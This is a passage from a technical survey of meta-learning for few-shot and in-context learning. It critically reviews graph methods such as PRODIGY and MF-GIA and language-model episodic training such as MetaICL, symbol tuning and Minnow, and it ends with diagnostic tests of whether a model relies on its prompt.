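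Each kind of episode helped on a different kind of graph. On arXiv, neighbour matching alone gave nearly the full gain, while multi-task training alone was less than a point better than contrastive pretraining. Huang and colleagues suggest that the multi-task episodes were not diverse enough, which is plausible because MAG240M has only 153 labelled classes. On the knowledge graphs, neighbour matching alone was no better than contrastive pretraining on most tests. On FB15K-237 with 5, 10 and 20 classes, multi-task training alone beat the combination by 1.1 to 1.4 points. Huang and colleagues suspect that neighbour matching teaches the model to spot entities that occur together, which is the wrong strategy for naming the relation between them.

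They also removed parts of the neighbour-matching version and tested it on arXiv. Dropping the reconstruction of blanked features, which is not an episodic task, caused the largest loss, about 7 points on average. Training without corrupted data graphs lowered the score by about 3 points, as did training on 1-shot instead of 3-shot episodes. The 1-shot result fits the earlier evidence that the number of examples in training should match the number at test time.

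In one ablation, Huang and colleagues started from a version of PRODIGY with neither the corruption nor the reconstruction, and also removed the second network, which passes messages on the task graph. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.6% at 3-way, stayed at about 27.5% at 20-way, and rose from 18.5% to 19.7% at 40-way. With three examples per class, most of PRODIGY's accuracy on arXiv seems to come from good embeddings of the neighbourhoods, as expected if a single layer on the task graph does little more than compute a prototype.

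Huang and colleagues also compared PRODIGY with TENT, a few-shot method that trains on labelled classes from the test graph. On 3-way problems from arXiv's held-out classes, PRODIGY's neighbour-matching model scored 69.1% and TENT 65.1%. The neighbour-matching model had never trained on naming a paper's field, but it had trained on a graph about 700 times larger, so the result is better evidence about the value of plentiful unlabelled data than about the two designs.

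### How new the test graphs were

The tests of PRODIGY support a limited claim of transfer. Huang and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and tested it on different graphs with different sets of classes. But they tested the model trained on citations only on citations, and the model trained on a knowledge graph only on knowledge graphs. Each model also received its node features from the same pretrained language model in training and in testing, so the inputs had the same format and meaning. The tests therefore don't show how PRODIGY would perform on a graph of shoppers or molecules whose features are not text.

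The citation test was probably easier than "new graph, new classes" suggests. MAG240M and the arXiv graph both derive from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scholarly papers, and both use arXiv subject areas as labels, so many of the test papers and some of the test labels probably occur in the training graph too.

PRODIGY's lead over the contrastive baseline widened as the number of examples per class grew beyond the three used in training. Huang and colleagues take this to support the idea that the model learns the task by "reasoning about the common characteristics of prompt examples".

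The widening lead suggests that PRODIGY uses its examples better than a plain average does. An average gains little after the first few examples, as Cao and colleagues' noise factor of 1 + 1/k shows. But the lead doesn't show that the model reasons, since a logistic regression fitted to the same examples would also pull ahead of an average as the examples accumulate. A learned weighting that ignores unusual examples would explain the trend. Changing the labels in the prompt would test more directly how the model uses them.

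### Better prompts from the same data

*GraphPrompter* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept PRODIGY's training data and test settings but changed how the prompt is built. The model learns to give less weight to irrelevant edges in each neighbourhood. For each query, it selects three examples per class out of ten labelled candidates, favouring those most similar to the query. It also stores a few queries it has already classified with confidence and adds them to the prompt with their predicted labels.

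Accuracy rose from 73.1% with PRODIGY to 78.6% with GraphPrompter on 3-way arXiv, and from 59.6% to 66.9% on 40-way FB15K-237. Most of the PRODIGY figures come from the original paper, not from a replication. The comparison is also not quite 3-shot against 3-shot, because PRODIGY draws three of the ten available labelled examples per class at random, while GraphPrompter examines all ten. Lv and colleagues found that without the similarity search, GraphPrompter was only about 1% better than the baseline. A fairer comparison would give PRODIGY all ten examples in its prompt.

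Lv and colleagues ran PRODIGY on problems with more classes than the original tests covered. On FB15K-237 it scored 55.3% with 50 classes and 27.4% with 100, where chance is 1%. The 50-class score is in line with the published 59.6% for 40 classes. GraphPrompter led PRODIGY by 7 points at 50 classes but had almost no lead at 100.

They also tested One For All, which describes every node and edge in words and encodes them with a language model. Its accuracy on 5-way FB15K-237 averaged 75.4%, but the standard deviation across runs was 27 points.

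### Tests on other kinds of graphs

Zhuo and Luo (2026) report the most informative later test of PRODIGY in *Modality-free Graph In-context Alignment*. They train their own model, MF-GIA, on 10-way 5-shot episodes from two citation graphs, a graph of links between Wikipedia pages and a graph of product ratings. They then test it on other kinds of graphs, including shopping, co-authorship and social media graphs.

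They trained one version of PRODIGY on the same four graphs and another on MAG240M, and report the better of the two results. The table compares it with a standard graph network (GCN) that they pretrained on the four graphs and then fine-tuned on each support set.

| Test graph | Fine-tuned GCN, 1-shot / 5-shot | PRODIGY, 1-shot / 5-shot | MF-GIA, 1-shot / 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations), 7-way | 43.1% / 42.6% | 43.3% / 44.3% | 47.6% / 64.0% |
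| ogbn-Products (shopping), 47-way | 8.3% / 8.8% | 9.5% / 11.5% | 16.9% / 22.6% |
| Computers (shopping), 10-way | 36.4% / 41.1% | 40.3% / 45.8% | 41.5% / 53.7% |
| Physics (co-authorship), 5-way | 65.4% / 77.2% | 67.3% / 79.5% | 79.1% / 88.9% |
| BlogCatalog (social media), 6-way | 43.2% / 52.2% | 39.9% / 53.4% | 49.5% / 67.3% |

Across these graphs and three support-set sizes, PRODIGY beat the fine-tuned GCN in 11 of 15 settings, but never by more than five points, and the results often varied by more than that between runs. On Cora, it gained only one point from four additional examples per class. This weakens the claim that PRODIGY benefits much more from a larger support set, at least outside the original test conditions. The original tests did favour PRODIGY, since the model received text embeddings of 768 numbers, whereas Zhuo and Luo compressed each graph's own features to 64.

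Zhuo and Luo's results partially replicate PRODIGY's on FB15K-237. Their 3-shot figures for 5 and 40 classes match the published ones to the second decimal, including the margins, so they were probably copied. Their 10-way figure of 79.6% appears to come from a new run and is close to the published 81.1%.

MF-GIA describes each graph by its effect on a shared network. It computes one gradient step on the support set, starting from fixed weights, and records how the weights would change. Without changing the trained weights, a learned function turns this record, the graph's *fingerprint*, into a scale and a shift for the node features and another pair for the label vectors. Graphs with similar fingerprints therefore get similar adjustments, whatever kind of data their features came from.

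It beats PRODIGY by a large margin in most of the 5-shot tests, but it is hard to tell which part of the method is responsible. In Zhuo and Luo's equations, each query attends first to the support features and then to the label vectors, and neither step links a support example to its own label. The labels can affect the prediction only through the fingerprint and through label propagation, a final step that spreads the support labels along the edges of the test graph. Label propagation needs no meta-training and works well when neighbours tend to share a class. Zhuo and Luo don't describe such a step for the baselines, so it may account for much of the gap.

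One of their ablations better isolates the effect of episodic training. They replaced it with ordinary supervised pretraining followed by a prototype classifier, and 1-shot accuracy fell from 41.5% to 38.7% on Computers and from 79.1% to 75.3% on Physics. The benefit of three to four points is modest and comes from only two graphs.

Training on more varied graphs improved accuracy. Average 5-shot accuracy on Cora and three other test graphs was 45.6% after training on the larger citation graph alone and 60.7% after training on all four training graphs. Braccaioli and colleagues similarly found that additional image data sets improve transfer. Adding a different kind of graph helped at least as much as adding a second citation graph, although the product-ratings graph was the worst of the four when used alone.

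MF-GIA trained only on node classification, yet with 5 classes and 3 examples per class it scored 99.4% on FB15K-237, against PRODIGY's 88.0%. On WN18RR, a graph of relations between words, it scored 35.1% with 10 classes and 5 examples per class, below the 40.0% of AutoGFM, a model that adapts to each new graph by fine-tuning. Zhuo and Luo point out that AutoGFM had trained on edge tasks. When they also trained MF-GIA to predict whether an edge exists, its 5-shot accuracy rose by 1 to 3 points on the three graphs they tested.

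### Transformers for graph episodes

In *GILT*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the task graph with a transformer similar to those used for images. Their encoder averages each node's features over its neighbours four to six times in a row, without learned weight matrices. They found that a learned projection at this stage tended to overfit the features of the training graphs. Each support token concatenates the example's vector with the average vector of its class, and a query token has zeros in place of the class average. The support tokens attend to each other, then the query tokens attend to them. The model predicts the class whose average output is most similar to the query's.

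GILT uses the class average as the label vector, so each new class has its own vector and the number of classes is not capped as it is in CAML. One GILT model handles nodes, edges and whole graphs such as molecules. Its 22 training data sets contain 450,000 nodes in total, and none of them appear in the tests. That is less than half a per cent of the size of MAG240M, so a graph learner may not need a huge training graph if the smaller ones are varied. Ma and colleagues report that GILT has better few-shot accuracy than methods that rely on language models or tuning, and takes much less time.

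*Advancing Graph Few-Shot Learning via In-Context Learning* (2026) criticizes PRODIGY, along with other methods, for depending on extensive pretraining on large data sets. Pretraining PRODIGY took only a few hours on one graphics card, but a comparably large graph of the right kind may not exist for every application.

*Training Graph Foundation Models on The Web Graph* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains a model called Acacia on the graph of links between web pages. Its prompt contains a neighbourhood of up to 32 nodes around the query and one or two labelled examples per class, with at most 128 nodes in total. The examples are in separate subgraphs that share no nodes or edges with the query's neighbourhood, so the model cannot match the query to an example just because they are connected. With its weights fixed, Acacia beat both chance and an untrained copy of itself on all the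 data sets tested, including PubMed, a citation graph on which it had been close to chance without examples. Both are weak baselines, and a linear classifier fitted to the same examples would be a more demanding comparison.

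## Training language models on episodes

For a language model, an episode is one string of text. The trainer writes out the support examples, each followed by its label, adds the query, and has the model continue the string. If the bicycle mechanic wants to sort her customers' messages, the string might contain "The chain keeps slipping" followed by "repair", then "Do you open on Sundays?" followed by "question", and end with "My new brakes squeal". The right continuation is "repair".

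Unlike the label 3 in an image episode, a text label such as "repair" has a meaning outside the episode. A language model may also know from pretraining that squealing brakes need fixing, so it can often answer the query without using the support set. Two baselines help show what training on episodes adds: the same model with the same prompt but no meta-training, and a model trained on the same tasks without support examples.

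### MetaICL

Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, meta-trained GPT-2 Large, a language model with 770 million parameters. They drew on 142 English data sets, which cover text classification, question answering, paraphrase detection and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Each training step works like this:

1. Pick one training task at random.
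2. Draw k + 1 examples of it.
3. Write them in a row, leaving out the output of the last one.
4. Adjust the weights to make the missing output more probable.

In symbols, step 4 raises

$$\ln p_\theta(y_{k+1} \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{k+1})$$

which is the Matching Networks objective with a single query. Here k is 16 and counts all the support examples, not the examples per class. Because Min and colleagues draw them at random, some classes may have only one or none.

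These episodes keep each data set's original label words throughout training, so the model could learn to recognise a data set and answer from its weights. Yin and colleagues made MAML fail in this way by giving image classes fixed labels. MetaICL's tests use different data sets, where such knowledge helps little.

Min and colleagues tested seven ways of dividing the data sets between training and testing. In the first, they trained on 61 data sets with at least 10,000 examples each and tested on 26 smaller ones. Two divisions use different data sets of the same type for training and testing. The other four hold back a whole type of task, such as question answering, from training. At test time, the model picks the most probable of the allowed answers. Classification tasks are scored by macro-F1, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, and other tasks by accuracy. Each result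 is the average over five random support sets.

### Predicting the input from the label

Min and colleagues also trained a second version, *Channel MetaICL*, which reverses the direction of prediction. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}$$

If all labels are equally likely beforehand, the most probable label is the one that makes the input most probable. Each label therefore comes before its input in the string, and the model learns to generate the last input. To classify a new input, the model computes the probability of the whole input after each possible label and picks the label that gives the highest probability.

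Suppose "My new brakes squeal" has a log-probability of −21 after "repair" and −23 after "question". The message is then e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable after "repair" as after "question", which gives "repair" 88% of the probability.

Ordinary scoring favours label words that the model finds likely for other reasons, such as having appeared near the end of the prompt. Channel scoring avoids this because the model never has to predict the label. Each training episode also provides a loss for every word of the query instead of a word or two of label, which probably helps.

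The table gives the scores on all test tasks. The untrained columns show GPT-2 Large with 16 examples in its prompt. The fourth column shows a model trained on the same tasks without support examples, and the last shows GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on the 16 examples.

| Training tasks → test tasks | Untrained | Untrained, channel | Trained without examples | MetaICL | Channel MetaICL | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
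| Large data sets → small ones | 38.2 | 43.1 | 35.6 | 43.3 | 49.1 | 46.4 |
| Classification → classification | 37.4 | 46.3 | 37.3 | 43.4 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Other types → classification | 37.4 | 46.3 | 36.8 | 38.1 | 50.6 | 50.7 |
| Question answering → question answering | 40.1 | 40.8 | 45.7 | 46.0 | 44.9 | 41.8 |
| Other types → question answering | 40.1 | 40.8 | 36.0 | 38.5 | 41.9 | 41.8 |
| Other types → inference | 34.0 | 39.9 | 40.7 | 49.0 | 54.6 | 44.3 |
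| Other types → paraphrase | 33.7 | 45.4 | 30.6 | 33.1 | 52.2 | 54.7 |

Averaged over the seven rows, the untrained model scores 37.3 with ordinary scoring and 43.2 with channel scoring. Meta-training raises these averages to 41.6 and 49.1. Changing the scoring rule requires no training and helps about as much as meta-training. In four of the seven rows, plain MetaICL scores below the untrained model with channel scoring. The rows share many test tasks, so the averages are only a rough guide.

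Fine-tuning is a stronger baseline. Channel MetaICL beat it in four rows, tied in one and trailed in two, and its results depended less on the choice of examples. In the first row, when each task used the worst of the five support sets, Channel MetaICL averaged 46.8 over the test tasks, against 40.0 for fine-tuning. Meta-training followed by fine-tuning on the 16 examples beat Channel MetaICL in six rows, but it requires a separate training run for every new task.

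Min and colleagues also compared Channel MetaICL with GPT-J, which has about eight times as many parameters and no meta-training. With channel scoring, GPT-J did better in four rows of the results table and worse in three, so meta-training helped roughly as much as an eightfold increase in size.

### A small test of unfamiliar subjects

Some of the test tasks concern subjects absent from training, such as finance, poetry, climate or medicine. On these tasks in the first division, Channel MetaICL scored 47.7, compared with 39.6 for the untrained model with channel scoring. With ordinary scoring, meta-training on episodes had almost no effect on unfamiliar subjects. Plain MetaICL scored 35.3, compared with 34.9 for the best untrained model without channel scoring and 35.4 for the model trained without examples.

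This comparison rests on very few tasks. In *MAML-en-LLM*, Sinha, Yue and colleagues (2024) counted only four tasks in unfamiliar domains in the first division and one each in the inference and paraphrase divisions. The highest score in Min and colleagues' results, 80.1 for plain MetaICL on inference in an unfamiliar domain, therefore comes from a single data set.

Sinha and colleagues also repeated the training with GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on newer versions of the data sets. On the same four tasks, plain MetaICL scored 42.5 and the model without meta-training scored 29.1, so this time ordinary scoring showed a large gain. On the single paraphrase task, plain MetaICL scored 59.9, whereas Min and colleagues had reported 34.0. The channel result was steadier, at 48.7 with meta-training and 42.7 without.

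### Choosing the training tasks

Min and colleagues trained MetaICL on sets of 7, 15, 30 and 61 tasks and found that scores generally rose with the number of tasks. The choice of tasks also mattered when they compared two sets of 13, one mixing question answering, inference, relation extraction, sentiment, topics and hate speech, and the other containing only sentiment, topics and hate speech.

| Method | 13 diverse tasks | 13 similar tasks |
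|---|---|---|
| Trained without examples | 35.2 | 29.9 |
| MetaICL | 45.6 | 38.8 |
| Channel MetaICL | 47.2 | 45.3 |

The untrained model scored 38.2 with ordinary scoring and 42.9 with channel scoring, so plain MetaICL gained almost nothing from the 13 similar tasks. It scored 45.6 after training on 13 diverse tasks, higher than the 43.3 it reached with all 61. The size of the benefit from diversity is uncertain because the comparison used only one set of each kind, and scores varied considerably with the choice of tasks. More varied training data also helped in the results on images and graphs.

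Min and colleagues also tested written instructions on 32 training tasks and 12 test tasks. MetaICL scored 40.4 without instructions, while a model trained on instructions without examples scored 37.1. With both, MetaICL scored 43.2 and Channel MetaICL 46.9. They conclude that examples and instructions complement each other. But the untrained model scored 45.2, higher than plain MetaICL, when its prompt contained both an instruction and 16 examples.

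### Examples in the prompt or gradient steps

MetaICL is meta-learning by the definition used since 2001, because its loss rewards the model for using the support examples. Sinha and colleagues object that it is really multi-task fine-tuning with examples added to the prompts. Unlike MAML, it never adapts its weights to a task during training. The practical question is whether adding MAML's inner loop makes the model better at learning from a prompt.

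Sinha and colleagues' method adds that loop, with gradient steps on one or four batches of prompts. At test time, the model learns only from its prompt, as in MetaICL. They report more wins than losses against MetaICL, but they count a win when either the one-batch or the four-batch version comes out ahead.

The results are more modest when averaged over the seven divisions. Across all test tasks, the better version scored 48.4 to MetaICL's 46.9 with channel scoring, and 41.0 to MetaICL's 41.2 with ordinary scoring. Training took about 12 hours instead of five.

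Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, compared the two ways of adapting more directly. *In-context tuning* is close to MetaICL, but its prompts also contain an instruction. Their MAML baseline takes gradient steps on the support set at test time too. They used two collections of tasks:

- LAMA asks for facts, such as the object that completes a given relation. The model chooses from 21,000 words. Chen and colleagues removed common answers so that copying an answer from the prompt would not help.
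- BinaryClfs contains 204 yes-or-no classification tasks. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50.

Training tasks in BinaryClfs were never similar to the test tasks. These are the results with five examples, or with none where stated:

| Method | LAMA, BERT-Large | BinaryClfs, GPT-2 Large |
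|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no examples | 12.7 | 51.0 |
| Untrained, examples in the prompt | 18.6 | 58.3 |
| Trained on instructions, no examples | 18.0 | 66.3 |
| MAML | 21.4 | 63.9 |
| Trained on instructions, then fine-tuned on the examples | 23.9 | 69.4 |
| In-context tuning | 24.3 | 69.8 |

In-context tuning beat MAML on both collections, but it scored only 0.4 points higher than the simpler method of instruction training followed by fine-tuning. On BinaryClfs, most of the improvement over the untrained model came from learning to follow instructions, and the five examples added 3.5 points.

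The clearest benefit of in-context tuning was stability. The order of the examples can change a language model's answer, and in-context tuning reduced the resulting variance in accuracy by 68% on LAMA and 83% on BinaryClfs. It also reduced the variance due to the choice of examples by 56% on LAMA and 40% on BinaryClfs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model becomes less sensitive because training exposes it to many different selections and orders of examples.

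### Replacing the label words

Neither method stops the model from relying on the meaning of a label. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) removed that shortcut in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*. They started with Flan-PaLM, a Google language model already trained on many tasks stated as written instructions, a process called *instruction tuning*. They then trained it on prompts from 22 classification data sets, with the instructions deleted and the labels replaced by random symbols. A positive film review might be labeled "foo" in one prompt and a number in another.

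Symbol tuning applies label remapping to words, using a pool of about 30,000 symbols. Each training prompt contained 2 to 10 examples per class. Wei and colleagues tested the models on 11 data sets that neither stage of training had used, with four examples per class and new symbols. Random guessing scores 42.4%.

Control copies of Flan-PaLM received the same number of extra training steps on ordinary instruction data. The last three columns use arbitrary labels and no instructions.

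| Parameters | Meaningful labels and instructions, before | The same, after symbol tuning | Arbitrary labels, before | After more instruction tuning | After symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9% | 57.6% | 44.2% | 45.6% | 52.8% |
| 62 billion | 74.3% | 75.5% | 50.5% | 54.3% | 60.3% |
| 540 billion | 82.2% | 84.4% | 58.1% | 59.5% | 63.6% |

Symbol tuning beat the control at every size, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. But symbol tuning lowered the smallest model's score by six points on prompts with meaningful labels, which Wei and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Symbol tuning on only one or two data sets also hurt larger models on these prompts, so variety in the training tasks matters here too.

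The improvement carried over to tasks unlike classification. In one test, the model had to use four examples to work out a rule for changing lists of numbers, such as removing the last item. The 62-billion-parameter model solved 67.2% of these problems after symbol tuning and 56.3% after the control. The gain was only four points for the largest model, so larger models may benefit less from this kind of training.

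Wei and colleagues also reversed the labels, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa. This is a more demanding test than random labels, which often reduce a language model's accuracy only slightly. A model that follows its prompt should do well, while one that relies on the usual meaning of the words should score below 50%. The largest Flan-PaLM scored 20.7% before symbol tuning and 54.7% after it. The tuned model had mostly stopped defaulting to the usual meanings, but on average it applied the reversed labels barely better than chance. Flan-PaLM had partly lost this ability during instruction tuning, since the original PaLM models could follow reversed labels to some extent.

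### Episodes in invented languages

Remapping can also change the meaning of every word in the prompt. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023), each episode has its own small language, generated from random rules, and the model must translate phrases into rows of coloured circles. In one such language, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green one, "fep" turns the circle before it into three, and "kiki" swaps the phrases on either side of it. So "dax fep" gives three red circles, and "wif kiki dax fep" gives three red circles and then a green one.

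Lake and Baroni trained a transformer with 1.4 million weights on 100,000 of these episodes. Each contained 14 translated phrases as support examples and 10 new phrases as queries. They also gave a version of the task to 25 people, who translated 80.7% of the new phrases correctly. The most systematic of ten training runs reached 82.4% when they sampled answers from the model's output probabilities, and 100% when they took its most probable answer.

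The first two figures are close partly because Lake and Baroni included typical human errors in the training targets, at about the rate people make them. Benchmarks without human data give better evidence for meta-learning. In SCAN, a network translates instructions into actions, and the training data for one test contains the verb "jump" only once, on its own. An ordinary transformer got 99.3% of the new phrases with "jump" wrong. The same architecture got 0.2% wrong after training on episodes that kept reshuffling word meanings.

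The method had a 100% error rate on tests where the correct output was longer than any in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a similar benchmark. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning helps with new examples inside a familiar kind of episode, but not with new kinds of episode. The 0% score that Willkomm and colleagues found on an unfamiliar rule fits this conclusion.

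*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar success on another task, in which a meta-trained network correctly handled combinations of colours and animals missing from its support examples. Like people, the network did better when related trials came in blocks than when they were mixed.

### Learning a word from a few sentences

*Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Minnow, a method that trains language models on episodes of ordinary English with one unknown word. Minnow builds each episode from five sentences that contain the same word, and replaces that word with a placeholder. For "ski", one sentence might be "People [blank] on tall mountains where there's lots of snow". The model learns to predict each sentence from the ones before it, so each sentence is first a query and then a support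 example. The placeholder is the same in every episode, so the model cannot store a separate meaning for each word in its weights.

Wang and colleagues first trained small models from scratch on about as much text as a child hears in a year. In the test, the model matches a new sentence to one of four unknown words, each illustrated by four sentences, so chance is 25%. A model trained on speech to children scored 72%, and one trained on a broader mixture of texts scored 77%. Llama-3 8B, which was trained on vastly more text, scored 71% and 78% on the same tests.

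Applying Minnow to Llama-3 8B itself raised these two scores to 79% and 87%. On a harder test, where the model must tell from one sentence whether an unknown word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, accuracy on pairs of categories rose from 64% to 83%. The sentences in this test are about unrelated topics, so the model cannot classify the word by matching topics.

Training froze all of Llama-3's weights except the vectors of the placeholder and of the marker between sentences. Llama-3 must therefore have already had most of the ability to learn a word from context, and Minnow provided a better way to trigger it. The baseline prompts used the made-up word "dax" instead of the placeholder, which Wang and colleagues note may have misled the model and weakened the baseline.

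Writing new sentences was harder. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose between sentences written by Llama-3 before and after Minnow training. For ordinary words, it preferred the Minnow version 52% of the time and the original 32%, and the rest were ties. With the instruction-tuned Llama-3 and invented concepts that combine two real things, such as a cello and a bagpipe, it preferred the original, 52% to 36%. Some of the sentences written after Minnow training contained factual errors or only reworded the examples.

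### What a prompt can and cannot change

Minnow's success with two trained vectors raises the question of how far a prompt can take a model whose other weights stay fixed. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give an answer for an idealised model. If a network trains until it predicts as well as possible on sequences from many tasks, it behaves like this Bayesian predictor:

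$$\xi(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\; P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, d\tau$$

Here $x_{<n}$ is everything in the prompt so far and $\tau$ is a task. The predictor averages the predictions of all the training tasks, weighting each by how well that task explains the prompt. A support set works by shifting these weights.

For example, suppose each training task is a coin with its own probability of heads, and all probabilities are equally common. After n flips with h heads, the ideal predicted probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). With 2 heads in 10 flips, that is 25%, and with 20 in 100 it is about 21%. A long enough prompt in which 20% of the flips are heads can therefore make the predictor act as if the coin's probability of heads were 20%.

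No prompt can prepare the same predictor for a coin that is equally likely to have a bias of 20% or 80%. More flips concentrate its probability around a single bias, so no sequence of flips leaves exactly two candidates. In Genewein and colleagues' experiments with small LSTMs and transformers, tuned prompts failed on this mixture, while adjusting the weights could succeed. Prompting can also fail if the new task requires behaviour unlike any in training, because examples cannot raise the probability of a task that started at zero.

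This gives a reason to expect both the benefit that Min and colleagues found from diverse training tasks and the failures on unfamiliar structures in Lake and Baroni's tests. Real models fall short of the ideal, and nobody knows the exact range of tasks a large language model was trained on, so it is hard to tell in advance whether a task is new to it.

### Instruction tuning and newer models

Instruction tuning can be seen as training on episodes with no support examples. The model learns to perform a task from its description, and any skill at using examples is a by-product. MetaICL and in-context tuning include support examples, and symbol tuning removes the description. Since most chat models are now instruction-tuned, a practical question is whether they still need further training on episodes.

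Whether instruction tuning helps a model use examples seems to depend on what the examples are for. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) distinguish tasks where examples bring out an ability the model already has from tasks where they supply information it otherwise lacks, such as one person's earlier survey answers. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. On tasks where the examples supply new information, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On general ability tests with examples, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two.

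Their remedy is close to MetaICL. They collected more than 90 tasks, set some aside for testing, and fine-tuned the base models on episodes from the rest, with the examples in random order and the loss computed only on the outputs. On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, the tuned model matched the base model's accuracy in ten of 15 comparisons, beat it in three and fell below it in two. In 14 of the 15, it assigned higher probability to the correct answers. So this training mostly avoids the damage from instruction tuning and gives better-calibrated probabilities, but it seldom makes the model much more accurate than the base model given the same prompt.

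*Seeing the Unseen* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. With 32 examples in the prompt, instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen all beat their base versions at detecting illicit promotion. But the models probably learned much of what makes a promotion illicit during training, which would make this a task of the first kind. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compares base models prompted with examples to instruction-tuned models and suggests that both depend on patterns from pretraining.

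Instruction-tuned models do not always benefit from examples. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested 20 of them on very simple instructions and found that only 12 improved when the prompt included three examples. Size did not explain the difference. The Qwen models with 1.5, 3, 32 and 72 billion parameters improved, while those with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion did not.

Meta-training still helps most when pretraining offers little guidance. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) continues pretraining a language model on artificial tables generated from millions of random causal models, with up to 1,024 labelled rows in each prompt. Without being trained on the test tasks, the model kept improving in accuracy as the number of examples rose from 8 to 1,024, and it matched a random forest, which must be fitted to each table.

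*To Think or Not to Think* (Kothapalli, Fatahibaarzi et al., 2025) uses abstract puzzles in which each episode has its own hidden multi-step rule. Some support examples show the intermediate steps, and others give only the answer. Small transformers trained only on fully worked examples came to depend on them. The largest scored about 93% when every example in the prompt showed its steps, but about 18% when none did.

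Their solution varies the share of worked examples from one training episode to the next. Episode j of T includes each example's steps with probability $(j/T)^\alpha$, and the trainer then shuffles the episodes. On average, half of all examples show their steps when α = 1, and a third do when α = 2. Meta-training with these mixtures raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 language models on new symbolic problems by up to 130% in relative terms, equivalent to going from 20% to 46%.

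None of these projects meta-trained a model near the current frontier, and the benefits may not fully carry over, since the largest Flan-PaLM showed smaller gains. Research has also moved beyond labelled examples. For example, *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train language models across repeated attempts at a task.

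## Checking that the model uses the prompt

A model can label a query correctly in three ways. It can recall the class from training, as MAML did in Yin and colleagues' experiments. It can recognise a familiar kind of task from the prompt and answer from what it already knows, as a language model may do with film reviews marked "positive" and "negative". Or it can learn a new link between inputs and labels from the support set. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) call the second *task recognition* and the third *task learning*. All three can produce the same accuracy, so we can't tell from a good score which one the model relies on.

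### Five tests

Each of these tests changes one thing about the episodes and measures the effect on accuracy.

1. Use classes that were absent from training. A model that recalls its classes falls to chance. A model that recognises tasks may still do well, because new classes can belong to a familiar kind of task.
2. Change the support labels. To flip them, swap the labels of two classes throughout the support set and count an answer as correct if it follows the swap. A model that learns keeps its score, and one that answers from prior knowledge drops far below chance. To shuffle them, give every support example a random label and score against the true labels. A model that learns then falls to chance, while one that recognises the task hardly changes.
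3. Add support examples. Accuracy should rise if the model learns from them. The tasks must be new, because on a training task extra examples also make it easier to tell which task it is.
4. Replace the labels with arbitrary symbols. Only the support set can connect such a label to a class, so a model that merely recognises the task falls to chance.
5. Remove the support set, or only the examples of the query's class. Any accuracy above chance then comes from the weights.

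Suppose two language models sort the bicycle mechanic's messages into "repair" and "question", so that chance is 50%. These scores are invented.

| Test | Model that learns | Model that only recognises |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, 4 examples per class | 90% | 90% |
| New classes (jobs for her, jobs for her apprentice) | 82% | 50% |
| Flipped labels, scored by the prompt | 88% | 10% |
| Random labels, scored by the true classes | 50% | 90% |
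| 16 examples per class | 95% | 90% |
| "foo" and "bar" as labels | 89% | 50% |
| No support set | 50% | 80% |

With an ordinary prompt, the two models look identical. Without a support set, the recognising model loses some accuracy because it can infer the task only from the message and the two label words.

Real models often follow the support set on some queries and answer from what they learned in training on others. Suppose a model follows the support set on a share *w* of queries and, with ordinary labels, is right 90% of the time either way. Its ordinary score is 90% whatever *w* is, but its flipped-label score is 0.9*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) = 0.1 + 0.8*w*. A flipped-label score of 50% can therefore mean that the model follows the prompt half the time, not that it is guessing. The 54.7% that the largest Flan-PaLM scored on reversed labels after symbol tuning could come from such a mixture.

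When Chan and colleagues tested in-context learning, they compared only the model's scores for the two labels in the prompt, so chance was 50%. If they had scored against all 1,600 labels, a model that picked one of those two at random would have looked far better than chance.

### Rare classes and varied examples

Chan and colleagues used permanent labels, and the training data affected whether a model recalled a label or read it from the context. In their bursty sequences, the query's class appeared three times among the eight labelled examples. Another class also appeared three times, so that copying the most common label would not work. In-context learning needed both bursty sequences and many classes. Rotating and mirroring the characters raised the number of classes from 1,600 to 12,800 and strengthened in-context learning further.

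More variation within a class also tended to strengthen in-context learning, which surprised the researchers. In the easiest condition, every picture of a character was identical. Other conditions added random noise, and the hardest used drawings by 20 different people. Apparently, variation made the classes harder to memorise and hurt recall more than it hurt matching within the context.

To find how much skew lets one model do both kinds of learning, Chan and colleagues made the frequency of the *r*th most common class proportional to 1/*r*^α. With α = 0, all classes were equally common and the model used only the context. With α = 3, the three most common classes made up 97% of the data and in-context learning disappeared. With α = 1, roughly the skew of word frequencies, the model memorised the ten most common classes and still learned new ones in context. Those ten classes account for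 about 29% of the data, so recall is little help on many sequences.

Trainers who reshuffle labels in every episode do not need this to block recall. It matters more when labels have to keep their meaning, as in ordinary text.

### How many tasks it takes

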